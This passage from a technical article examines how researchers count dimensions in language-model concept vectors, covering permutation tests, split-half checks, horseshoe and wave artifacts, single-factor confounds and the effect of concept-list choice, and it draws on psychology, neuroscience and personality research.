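The number of directions also changes from layer to layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) measured angles between directions in activation space and compared them with angles from shuffled data. Shuffled data gave the widest range of angles in layers with a low participation ratio, where a few directions hold most of the variance. The rank correlation between this range and the participation ratio was between −0.78 and −0.98, depending on the model. So a threshold that suits one layer may be wrong for another.

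### What shuffling destroys and what it keeps

Parallel analysis could avoid assuming a particular kind of noise, because it shuffles the real data. Nobody proved that it works for decades, until Dobriban (2017) did so for some large datasets in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*.

Dobriban treats the data table as signal plus noise, where the signal is a few factors that each affect many columns in a coordinated way. Shuffling each column separately breaks up this coordination and turns the signal into something like weak noise. If the real noise isn't coordinated between columns, shuffling leaves its overall behavior unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table then estimates the largest eigenvalue that noise alone would produce. Under these conditions, parallel analysis keeps every factor clearly above the noise and drops every factor clearly below it.

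The proof requires many columns relative to the number of rows, which concept studies have. It also requires each factor to affect more than a few columns. If a factor affects only one column, shuffling that column doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled table has a component just as large as the real one.

This second condition makes the result depend on the choice of axes. In the earlier PCA example, the four emotions had centered activations of (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the first eigenvalue was 9. The second column can be arranged in 24 ways relative to the first, and the average first eigenvalue over all of them is 7.5. The first component passes Horn's original standard, which used the average, because 9 exceeds 7.5.

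The same four points can also be described by their positions on the two components: (4.24, 0), (−4.24, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The first column now has a variance of 9, which shuffling cannot reduce, so the first eigenvalue of the shuffled table is never below 9. The component therefore fails, even though only the axes have changed and the emotions have not moved relative to one another.

To build a better null model for activations, the analyst shuffles the concept labels on the texts, recalculates the mean activation for each concept, and finds the components of the resulting vectors. Shuffling leaves each activation unchanged, so it preserves the correlations between coordinates and removes only the connection between activations and concepts. Rotating the axes does not affect the result.

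In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used this kind of null model to study arithmetic in three language models, each with 4,096 coordinates. One concept was the last digit of a sum or product. They grouped the problems by this digit, averaged the activations in each group, and calculated the components of the ten means. They then shuffled the digit labels 1,000 times and kept each leading component that exceeded the 99th percentile of its shuffled counterparts.

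Before any preprocessing, at least one component passed the test in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The median number of dimensions was nine, the maximum for a concept with ten values. The test tends to keep many components when there are many texts, because random groups of texts then have nearly identical means and even a small real difference stands out. The analysis of health data from 33,860 people kept 177 factors for a similar reason.

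Passing the test also does not show that a direction belongs to the concept the analyst had in mind. Kumar and colleagues found that 78–91% of concept pairs shared directions more than chance would predict. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a model that represents only the 21 would appear to represent the answer's last digit too. When they removed such related concepts, the evidence for a particular geometric shape grew stronger in 19% of the cases they tested. In the other 81%, they concluded that the concept had inherited its shape from a related one.

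### How a strong component hides weaker ones

A very strong component can also make parallel analysis miss weaker ones, because the shuffled data still contain all of the strong component's variance. Dobriban calls this shadowing, and it happened in the simulation with four correlated factors.

We can estimate its size for Gemma's emotion vectors. The first three components hold 51.7% of the variance. If noise were equally strong in all directions, a further component would need about 0.83% of the total variance to pass. But the real noise can account for at most the remaining 48.3%, so the largest component it would produce by chance is 0.83% × 0.483, or about 0.4% of the total. Any component between 0.4% and 0.83% would therefore fail only because the first three are so large. Dobriban points out that the hidden factors are always weak compared with the others. Missing them may matter little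 in a summary of the data, but it is a serious error when counting how many dimensions exist.

Kearns's benchmark scores may show the same effect. Large models do better than small ones on most of the 19 tasks, and parallel analysis kept five factors. After Kearns removed the effect of model size, the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 and a sixth factor narrowly passed.

The obvious fix is deflation, in which the analyst subtracts each component that passes the threshold, then recalculates the threshold from what remains. Dobriban and Owen developed a version that also replaces shuffling with a calculation based on the Marchenko–Pastur result. In simulations with one very strong factor, it recovered the weaker factors that ordinary parallel analysis missed.

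They then tried four methods on real genetic data from 1,043 people, with 9,730 genetic variants per person. Like the data in a concept study, this table has many more columns than rows.

| Method | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffled columns | 212 |
| Calculated threshold | 122 |
| Calculated threshold with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation, keeping only factors whose direction can be estimated accurately | 4 |

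The third method kept every possible component, because subtracting each one lowered the threshold enough for the next to pass. Nobody knows the correct number for these data, but the people formed visible clusters on at least the first eight components, so the last method's count of four is probably too low. Dobriban and Owen still prefer that method, because a factor is of little use if its direction is mostly error. A researcher who wants to steer a model along a component has the same reason to prefer it.

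Another problem is that some vectors are noisier than others. In the persona study, Lu and colleagues averaged activations over a model's responses in each role, and kept roles with as few as ten suitable responses out of a possible 1,200. If the responses are independent, an average of ten has 120 times the error variance of an average of 1,200. A badly estimated vector can lie so far from the others that it produces a component of its own. Shuffling the values within each column spreads that vector's large errors over all the rows, so the shuffled tables contain no such component, and the one in the original table looks significant even though it comes from noise.

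*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real component and noise that varies across the table. Parallel analysis kept eleven components. The paper's alternative leaves every number in its place and flips its sign with probability one-half. This breaks up the signal but keeps noisy rows noisy, so the artificial data have the same uneven noise as the real data. In the example, this method correctly kept one component. However, it would also reject a component that came from a single, truly unusual concept.

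*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) considers data with occasional extreme values or a mix of strong and weak factors, both of which raise the eigenvalues of shuffled data. In one simulation with 12 factors, making a single factor six times as strong as the others was enough to raise them. Jha replaces each number with its rank in its column before shuffling, so an activation of 8,000 counts no more than the highest value in any other column. But ranks also discard how far apart the concepts are, and a dominant component still leaves less variance for the other components.

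These repairs do not solve the main difficulty with activations, because flipping signs and shuffling columns both treat the errors in different coordinates as independent. In a language model, a change of topic or style moves thousands of coordinates together. Some of this variation remains in each concept's average and can form large components there. Shuffling the labels on the texts preserves these correlations, so it is safer when the individual activations are available.

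### Components that recur in new texts

Researchers can also measure the noise directly by calculating every concept vector twice, from separate sets of texts. With 1,200 stories for each emotion, they could use 600 for each set of vectors. A component that reflects chance features of the stories should not appear in both sets of vectors. Psychologists apply the same check to ratings of human emotions.

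The calculation is simple. Let t be a concept's true position along a component, and let e and f be the errors in the two halves. If the errors are independent and average zero, then on average

(t + e)² = t² + e²

(t + e)(t + f) = t²

Multiplying each concept's positions from the two halves removes the error that squaring its position from one half would include. For example, if four concepts have positions 3, 1, −1 and −3 on the first component of the first half, the variance is 5. If their positions in the second half are 2, 2, −2 and −2, the average product is (6 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4, so most of the variance is reproducible. If they are instead 1, −2, 1 and 0, the average product is zero, and the component was probably noise.

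Neuroscientists call this method cross-validated PCA. Stringer and colleagues used it in 2019 on recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that saw every image at least twice. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that they found around 30 dimensions with a set of 32 images and around 1,000 with a set of 2,800. Both results were reproducible. The larger set gave the mice more differences to respond to, and the responses to 32 images cannot have more than 31 dimensions.

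The result shows a limitation of using reliability to count dimensions. A model could give 171 emotions arbitrary, unrelated positions but use exactly the same positions every time. All 170 components would then recur perfectly. Recurrence shows that a component is a stable property of the model for that list of concepts, but the list may still need the maximum number of dimensions. The Marchenko–Pastur baseline addresses the possibility that the positions are stable but unrelated. A claim of low dimensionality needs evidence both that the components recur and that the positions are related.

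How the texts are divided also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion. If both halves contain stories on all 100, a peculiarity in how the model represents fear in stories about one topic could appear in both halves and be mistaken for part of how it represents fear in general. Putting 50 different topics in each half would be a stricter test.

Splitting the texts can also correct the participation ratio, which noise raises by adding a little variance in every direction. Two components with a variance of 50 each have a participation ratio of 2, but adding a variance of just 0.01 in each of 4,608 directions raises it to about 4.3. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the variance responsible for this error differed by a factor of 700 among the models it compared. The paper corrected for it by splitting the contexts in half and calculating the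 ratio from the products between the halves.

Small samples have the opposite effect, making the ratio too low. Chun and colleagues trace this bias to terms in the calculation that multiply a row or column by itself, and they remove it by averaging only over different rows and columns. They tested the correction on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary ratio was much too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value for the full set. The ordinary ratio still correctly showed dimensionality rising toward the middle layers and then falling, so it may be adequate for comparing layers even when its value is wrong.

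For Gemma's emotion vectors, the small-sample correction makes little difference. The participation ratio was between about 6 and 10, and Chun and colleagues' formula raises it to between 6.2 and 10.6. The bias is large only when the ratio is close to the number of concepts.

### What does a 70% threshold show?

Many studies of activations skip these tests and count how many components explain a chosen share of the variance. Lu and colleagues did this for 275 character roles. They computed separate vectors for responses that fully adopted a role and responses that only partly adopted it, so they had more vectors than roles.

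| Model | Components in total | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

These numbers are far from what chance would produce. By the Marchenko–Pastur result, 448 vectors of pure noise spread across all 4,608 of Gemma's directions would need about 250 components to explain 70% of the variance. Even if the noise filled only 100 directions, they would need more than 50. The persona vectors are clearly concentrated in a few directions, which may be enough for compressing the data or drawing a useful map.

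But the threshold does not show that Gemma's persona space has four dimensions. The other 30% of the variance could be noise, or it could contain dozens of weak but reproducible distinctions between roles. The count would also change with the threshold.

It also doesn't follow that Llama distinguishes personas in more ways than Gemma does. Suppose a model has 20 equally strong components, so 14 of them account for 70% of the variance. If the variance along one component becomes 30 times larger, six components are enough to reach 70%, even though the model still has all 20. A low count can therefore mean that one direction is very strong, possibly because a few coordinates have outlying values.

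Lu and colleagues provide more informative evidence by comparing components across three models. The first component, which separates roles like consultant and reviewer from roles like ghost and bard, orders the roles almost identically in all three, with correlations above 0.92. The second is similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), where it runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but less similar in Gemma (below 0.61). The third correlates only moderately between Qwen and Llama (0.56), and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either. Only the first component is clearly common to all three models, although the others may be real features of the models in which they appear. Lu and colleagues also passed Gemma's responses through its base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The first three components closely matched the originals, with cosine similarities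 of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

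## Can one variable look like several dimensions, and many variables like one?

A component can exceed every chance threshold and recur in new texts without representing a separate cause. A single variable can produce many reliable components, and hundreds of unrelated causes can produce just one. Both effects come from the geometry of the data, so a larger sample does not remove them.

### How one political spectrum fills many dimensions

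Suppose three legislators, one on the left, one in the center and one on the right, vote on two bills. Only the left legislator opposes the first bill, and only the right legislator supports the second. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, their votes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neighbors are 1 apart. The two extremes are √2, or about 1.4, apart, rather than the 2 they would be on a straight line, so the three points form a right angle. The only variable is position from left to right, yet the points need two dimensions. A fourth legislator farther to the right, with a bill that only this legislator supports, would add a third dimension.

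*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) uses a model of this kind to explain a pattern in US House of Representatives votes. The paper compares 401 members on 669 votes from 2005 using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that the distances between them match their measured dissimilarities. The members form two curved bands, one for each party. Statisticians call such bands horseshoes, and ecologists and archaeologists often find them too.

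For a single party whose members' positions x run evenly from 0 to 1, Diaconis and colleagues derived the first two components:

first ≈ sin(3.67(x − ½))

second ≈ cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first rises from left to right over almost the whole range. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so it separates moderates from extremists. An analyst might mistake it for a second political dimension, such as willingness to compromise, although it depends only on x.

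The curve bends because dissimilarity levels off as distance along the spectrum increases. If dissimilarity kept growing in proportion to that distance, scaling would recover a straight line. But beyond a certain distance, all pairs of members look about equally different, and a straight line cannot reproduce that.

Psychologists call this the Guttman effect. In 1954, Louis Guttman described tests that can be ordered so that the correlation between two tests falls the farther apart they are, and called this arrangement a simplex. If the order closes into a circle, it is a circumplex. He also worked out the components of an ideal attitude scale. The first follows the order of the items, the second is U-shaped, and each later one has one more bend than the one before. He interpreted the second as the intensity of the attitude. Similarly, a U-shaped second component among emotion vectors could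 look like arousal even if the model represented only valence.

### Why a circle produces waves

On a circle, the components are exact sine and cosine waves. We can check this by hand for the four seasons, assuming a similarity of 0.4 between adjacent seasons and 0.1 between opposite ones.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
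| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Multiplying it by the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), which is 0.9 times the same wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The wave (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.3. The remaining eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), disappears when we subtract the mean.

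If the similarities are inner products of the seasons' vectors (matching coordinates multiplied together, then summed), these eigenvectors give the seasons' positions on the principal components. The first two components each account for 43% of the variance and arrange the seasons in a circle. The third accounts for 14% and places spring and autumn above summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

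The same argument works for any number n of evenly spaced items. Let c(d) be the similarity of two items d steps apart, and take a wave that goes through k cycles around the circle. Multiplying the row for item j by this wave gives

Σ c(d) cos(2πk(j + d)/n) = [Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/n)] × cos(2πkj/n)

where both sums run over all steps d around the circle. The equality follows from expanding the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because an item is equally similar to its neighbors d steps ahead and d steps behind. The expression in brackets is the same for every item, so it is the eigenvalue. A sine wave with k cycles has the same eigenvalue, which is why the components come in pairs.

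The later pairs add no new variable. If θ is an item's angle on the circle, the first pair is cos θ and sin θ, and the second is cos 2θ and sin 2θ. An item's position on the first pair determines its position on all the others. For example, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

### Months and years in language models

Writing about the calendar has roughly this symmetry. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) measured how often two words appear near each other relative to chance. For two months, this value depends mainly on the interval between them. Word-embedding models, which give every word a single fixed vector, learn vectors whose inner products approximate these values. The table of similarities between months is therefore nearly circulant, so the months form a circle.

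The team found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. They treat the year as a circle of length 2 and write σ for the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. The variance of the n-th pair of components is then proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

A σ of 0.5 corresponds to three months. The third column below applies to many words spread evenly over the year, and the fourth to exactly 12 months.

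| Pair of components | 1/(1 + σ²π²n²) | Share of variance, many words | Share of variance, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.288 | 54% | 56% |
| Second | 0.092 | 17% | 19% |
| Third | 0.043 | 8% | 10% |
| All later ones | 0.114 | 21% | 15% |

Although the time of year is the only variable here, an analyst who used a 70% threshold would report four dimensions, and the participation ratio for the 12 months is about 5.4. Both numbers also depend on σ, so they partly reflect how sharply word use differs between neighboring dates. If co-occurrence fell off five times as fast, the first pair would hold only about 20% of the variance with a large number of words, and the participation ratio would be much higher.

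Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and language model activations. They then deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia data. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This supports the idea that one variable, the time of year, affects a large part of the vocabulary.

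The proof covers only word embeddings. Language models also adjust their vectors to the context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

Years form an open curve because they do not repeat. Their components are again waves, and the faster waves add ripples to the curve. These ripples help in reading off a date. In the Wikipedia embeddings, a weighted sum of the components predicted the year more accurately as it included faster waves. A model may therefore need several dimensions to store a single variable in a convenient form, as in the earlier example of valence on a curve.

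*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the result to other symmetries. One example is musical chords, whose relationships stay the same when a musician moves a piece to another key. In 371 Bach chorales, this key symmetry and a related one accounted for 82% of the variation in how often the 24 major and minor chords appear near one another. The circles Storan and colleagues predicted from the key symmetry matched the chord vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

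They also reanalyzed language models' activations for stars and other celestial objects, which earlier researchers had described as lying on a sphere. Two coordinates specify a position in the sky, but the waves on a sphere come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. The leading components followed this pattern in five of the seven models. The first three groups contain 15 components, all determined by the same two coordinates.

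### Waves from random drift

Wave-like components also appear in data with no such structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a point that took 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions. With so many dimensions, any two random steps are almost perpendicular, so three successive positions form a right angle, just like the three legislators. The components of the path are again waves, and the k-th holds a share of the variance equal to

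6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% of the variance for the first component and 15% for the second, so a plot of the two shows 76%. The plot is a smooth curve, although the walk has no destination and each step is independent of the others. Karkada and colleagues' formula gives the same shares when σ is very large, except that each share applies to a pair of components.

Researchers often record a network's parameters throughout training and plot the path on its first two principal components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances of the components for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Because a random walk can also have most of its variance in two components, a plot that captures most of the variance is weak evidence that training follows a simple, low-dimensional path.

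Neuroscientists have a similar problem, which Shinn named "phantom oscillations" in 2023. As Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, PCA produces waves from any signals that vary smoothly over time or space, and also from copies of one signal with slightly different timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows why timing has this effect. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same signal z(t), but neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

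z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢz′(t)

where z′(t) is the rate at which the signal changes. The neurons differ in τᵢ, so PCA finds a component for z′ as well as one for z, even though there was only one signal.

Two studies of neural networks have tried to rule out such artifacts. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sets of regression problems. On a plot of the first two components, some models moved toward a general solution and then turned toward one that worked only for the training problems. The researchers warn that such turning points can appear without any meaningful cause, but they accepted this one because the models' error on unfamiliar problems began to rise at the same time.

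In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the properties of atomic nuclei. The vectors for proton number formed a helix. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. But the leading components in this network also separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone would not produce that split, because neighboring numbers fall on opposite sides.

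Kitouni and colleagues also set all but the first few components to zero and found that the network kept most of its accuracy. This shows that the network can work using only those components, but not that each one represents a different variable. A network that represented a single variable, the month, with several pairs of waves could pass the same test.

### How many causes produce one factor

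The opposite error is to infer a single cause from a single strong factor. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson made artificial test scores from throws of dice and showed that the same correlations could arise without a general ability.

Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, which Thomson later called bonds, and each test uses a random half of them. A person's score on a test is the sum of its 500 bonds. Two tests share about 250 bonds, so their correlation is about 250/500 = 0.5. With 20 tests, the first eigenvalue is about 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and each of the others is about 0.5. The Kaiser rule, the scree test and parallel analysis would all give one factor, which explains more than half of the variance.

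But no general ability exists in this example. The probability that all 20 tests share even one of the 1,000 bonds is about one in a thousand. More generally, if test i uses a fraction pᵢ of the bonds, the correlation between tests i and j is about √(pᵢpⱼ). A one-factor model with loadings √pᵢ predicts the same correlations, so its good fit cannot show which account is correct.

Concept vectors could contain a factor of this kind. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated features, each with its own direction in activation space, and every emotion activates a random subset of them. Subtracting the mean vector removes most of what the emotions share. But if half of the 171 emotions activated 200 features and the rest activated 400, the first principal component would still hold about 5% of the variance, several times as much as the second. It would separate emotions that activate many features from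 those that activate few. A researcher might call it intensity, although none of the features represents intensity.

Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation of general intelligence in 2006. In their model, called mutualism, abilities begin independently and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary may make it easier to learn to reason, for instance, and better reasoning may help a child to learn new words. Once growth stops, each ability satisfies

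xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would have reached on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to it.

Suppose ten abilities have uncorrelated, equally variable values of K, and every M between different abilities is 0.08. If someone's K is one point higher for all ten, each final level rises by 1/(1 − 9 × 0.08), or about 3.6 points. Differences between one person's abilities are divided by 1.08. The first component therefore holds 62% of the variance, and any two abilities have a correlation of about 0.58. Because the values of K were uncorrelated, this single factor must have arisen during development.

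A common cause, overlapping bonds and mutual support can therefore all produce a single strong factor, but an intervention should have different effects in each case. Changing a common cause would affect every ability directly, while changing one bond would affect only the tests that use it. If the abilities support one another, training one would gradually improve the rest. Researchers can make such changes much more easily in a network than in a person.

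### How can an analyst tell the difference?

A list of eigenvalues is not enough to judge a dataset's dimensionality. Dyer and Kording give an example of three datasets with the same principal components: an ordinary cloud of points, a set of several clusters, and a drawing of a dinosaur made from a single line.

A useful first check is to plot each later component against the earlier ones. The correlation between two components is always zero, so only the shape of the plot can reveal a dependence between them. The points usually cover an area if there are two independent variables, but lie along a curve if there is only one. For the months, plotting the cos 2θ component against the cos θ component gives a parabola.

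Analysts can make this check more precise by fitting a curve to some of the concepts and testing whether it predicts the later components of the others. This doesn't work for a very short list, such as the seven weekdays, because a flexible curve can pass through almost any seven points. It also becomes less reliable for the highest components, which oscillate so quickly that a few dozen points on a curve can look like a cloud.

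Other methods of analysis can also introduce shapes that are not in the data. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) reanalyzed the 88 fossil teeth that Jolliffe and Cadima had used to illustrate PCA. Many of the teeth appear to form a cluster on the first two components, which explain about 94% of the variance in this analysis. Marchetti also used t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep close neighbors together, and persistent homology, which links points at increasing distances and records how long each loop lasts. Both suggested a ring without clusters.

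However, the ring was clear only when Marchetti used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two points from the mean and ignores their distances from it. The teeth lie close to a plane, and ignoring distance from the center would make almost any flat cloud look something like a circle. Four PCA-based rules gave two dimensions. Marchetti reduced the answer to one because PCA overcounts the dimensions of curved shapes, but this correction is justified only if the ring is real.

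Another check is to compare the linear dimension with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. If PCA needs ten components but the points lie on a curve, the ten components probably describe one variable. Some estimators count how many neighbors each point has within a given radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a plane.

This method can fail on the curves discussed here. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially, the squared distance between two nearby dates is proportional to the time between them. Doubling the radius therefore reaches dates four times as far away in time and quadruples the number of neighbors, so the estimator returns two dimensions for one variable. Squared distance is also proportional to time in the random walk, so the same problem arises there.

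Another common estimator divides the number of points by the sum of ln(r₂/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, each month's two nearest neighbors are equally far away. Every ratio is then 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite.

Noise raises the estimate because it scatters points in every direction at short distances. Having too few points usually lowers the estimate when the true dimension is high. Ten points can mark ten positions along a line, but a grid with ten positions along each of six axes needs a million points. Spread evenly over six dimensions, 171 emotions would give fewer than three positions along each axis, too few for the distances between neighbors to reveal the shape.

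## How far does the choice of concepts and prompts decide the answer?

Retention rules, split-half checks and estimates of intrinsic dimension all start from a researcher's chosen list of concepts. They can't show whether a different list would have given a different number of dimensions, because the eigenvalues don't indicate which concepts the researcher left out or how often the list repeated the same concept under different names.

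### Ten words for one thing

Suppose a researcher studies ten unrelated concepts, each with a variance of 1. All ten eigenvalues are 1, so each component holds 10% of the variance. The researcher then replaces one of the concepts, fear, with ten near-synonyms such as "afraid", "scared" and "frightened". These correlate at 0.8 with one another and at zero with the other nine concepts. The list now has 19 entries, and the first component's share of the variance is

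(1 + 9 × 0.8) / 19 = 43%

The nine other concepts still have an eigenvalue of 1 each, but this is now only 5% of the total. Small differences between the synonyms add nine components of 1% each. The participation ratio falls from 10 to 4.7, although the model has not changed. Subtracting the mean, as PCA does, reduces the effect, but the largest component still rises from 11% to 31%.

A retention rule does not help here. Parallel analysis would find no factors among the ten unrelated concepts and one factor among the 19. That factor is real, since the synonyms do vary together, and more texts would only strengthen the evidence for it. But it would be wrong to call it the main dimension of the concept space, because it is large as a result of the researcher entering fear ten times.

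Raymond Cattell called such a factor a "bloated specific". The "specific" is the part of a variable that is unique to it. If a questionnaire asks about fear of spiders ten times in slightly different words, the ten items share that part, and the analysis returns it as a common factor.

Long lists of emotion words contain many near-repetitions. In Gemma, Hollowell found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared", and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". The list of emotions also leans toward unpleasant ones, with 93 of the 171 on the negative half of Gemma's valence axis. Hollowell found that human ratings of the same words fully accounted for this lean, so it comes from the list and not from the model.

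The length of the list can matter too. Arousal matched a single component among Hollowell's 171 emotions, but not among the 27 in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. To learn why, Hollowell used the same model and stories to repeat the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions from the longer list. In two out of three sets, arousal no longer matched the second component, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

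### Dimensions that the list leaves out

The opposite error is to miss a dimension because the chosen concepts do not differ along it. A list of only emotions, for example, cannot show what separates emotions from other mental states.

A concept list that covers only part of an axis reduces the variance measured along it. If emotions are spread evenly along the valence axis and a researcher keeps only the unpleasant half, the variance along that axis falls to a quarter of its original value. If nothing else changed, valence's share in Gemma would drop from 26.7% to about 8%. The components that now rank second and third would rise to 17% and 15%, ahead of valence. An analyst might then conclude that valence is a minor feature of the model's emotion space.

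Neuroscientists have worked out how tightly an experiment can limit the result. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, wanted to explain why recordings from a hundred or more neurons so often reduce to a handful of dimensions. They proved that the participation ratio cannot exceed the number of neurons or a quantity they call neural task complexity, whichever is smaller. If an animal sees P separate stimuli, the task complexity is simply P. For a task that varies continuously, it is

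C × (range₁ × range₂ × …) / (length₁ × length₂ × …)

where each range is how far one task variable extends, each length is how far that variable must change before the neural activity looks appreciably different, and C is a constant.

In one example, a monkey reaches toward targets in eight directions. A reach lasts about 600 milliseconds, and in one monkey the activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so its path can bend into a new dimension only a few times before the reach ends. With the constant included, the reach's duration limits the activity to at most 3.8 dimensions. The reach directions cover a full circle, or 6.28 radians, and the activity changed appreciably over 1.82 radians, which multiplies the limit by 2.75, to 10.5. To reach that limit, the activity would have to explore new dimensions over time at every angle.

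The participation ratio was 7.1 in the first monkey, measured from 109 neurons. In a second monkey, it was 4.6 from 42 neurons, and the limit set by the task was 8.6. Discarding half or more of the neurons hardly changed the dimensionality. Gao and colleagues infer that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the first monkey's dimensionality above its task limit of 10.5, as long as the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, and that only a more varied task could. On their account, low dimensionality is evidence about the brain's circuits only if it is far below both the number of recorded neurons and the task limit, because a random surface with no structure except smoothness would reach the task limit.

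For 171 emotions, the simple limit on dimensionality is 171, or 170 after centering. Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), reports a participation ratio of 8.4 for Gemma, so the number of words does not explain the result. But the simple limit counts "afraid" and "scared" as two separate conditions. By the reasoning behind the formula for continuous tasks, words that the model barely distinguishes add almost nothing to the range, so a limit that allowed for this would be much lower than 170.

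### Five personality factors or six?

Personality psychologists have disagreed for decades over the number of personality dimensions, which depends on the word list used. Much of their evidence comes from lexical studies, in which researchers collect a language's common words for describing people, ask hundreds of volunteers to rate themselves or an acquaintance on each word, and factor-analyze the ratings. The rationale, as Saucier (2009) describes it in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, is that languages tend to acquire words for the differences between people that matter most socially. A defender of this approach could argue that having ten words for one trait reflects the trait's importance rather than a flaw in the list.

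Early studies in English, Dutch and German found the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (or openness). These five factors fitted other languages less well. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) report that in Italian and Hungarian, agreeableness split into two factors, and the five-factor solution had no factor for intellect. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, brought together studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and found a similar set of six factors in all seven languages.

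These six became the HEXACO model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Honesty-humility separates sincere and loyal people from greedy and conceited ones, and much of its content lies outside the Big Five.

The added languages are only part of the explanation. Saucier notes that many studies confirming the Big Five also produce the six factors if the analyst extracts one more. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO personality factors in the indigenous personality lexicons*, found six factors in English too, using 449 adjectives chosen for how often people use them to describe personality. *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* reports that stopping at five components gives something close to the Big Five.

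The case for six therefore depends on whether the extra factor recurs across languages. A comparison of 13 lexical studies found an average similarity of 0.75 between matching factors, where 1 would mean identical. Earlier comparisons of five-factor solutions found about the same value. The six factors therefore recur about as reliably as the five, and they describe one more way in which people differ.

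Researchers on both sides had also left words out. Most lexical studies exclude strongly evaluative words such as "wicked" and "outstanding", words for emotional states such as "sad", and words for effects on other people, such as "charming". The researchers wanted only words for lasting tendencies, and some feared that evaluative words would create a factor for extreme praise and blame. Saucier objected that the excluded words also describe qualities people can see in one another, and reviewed eight studies that had kept them.

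None of the eight studies reproduced the Big Five. The earliest produced seven factors, including one for highly positive evaluations and one for highly negative ones. Saucier looked for content that recurred across the studies and again found six factors, which matched the earlier six-factor model better than they matched the Big Five. Whether "wicked" belongs on the list depends on what one means by personality, which eigenvalues can't determine. Emotion researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose which feelings to ask about.

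### Choices in computing the vectors

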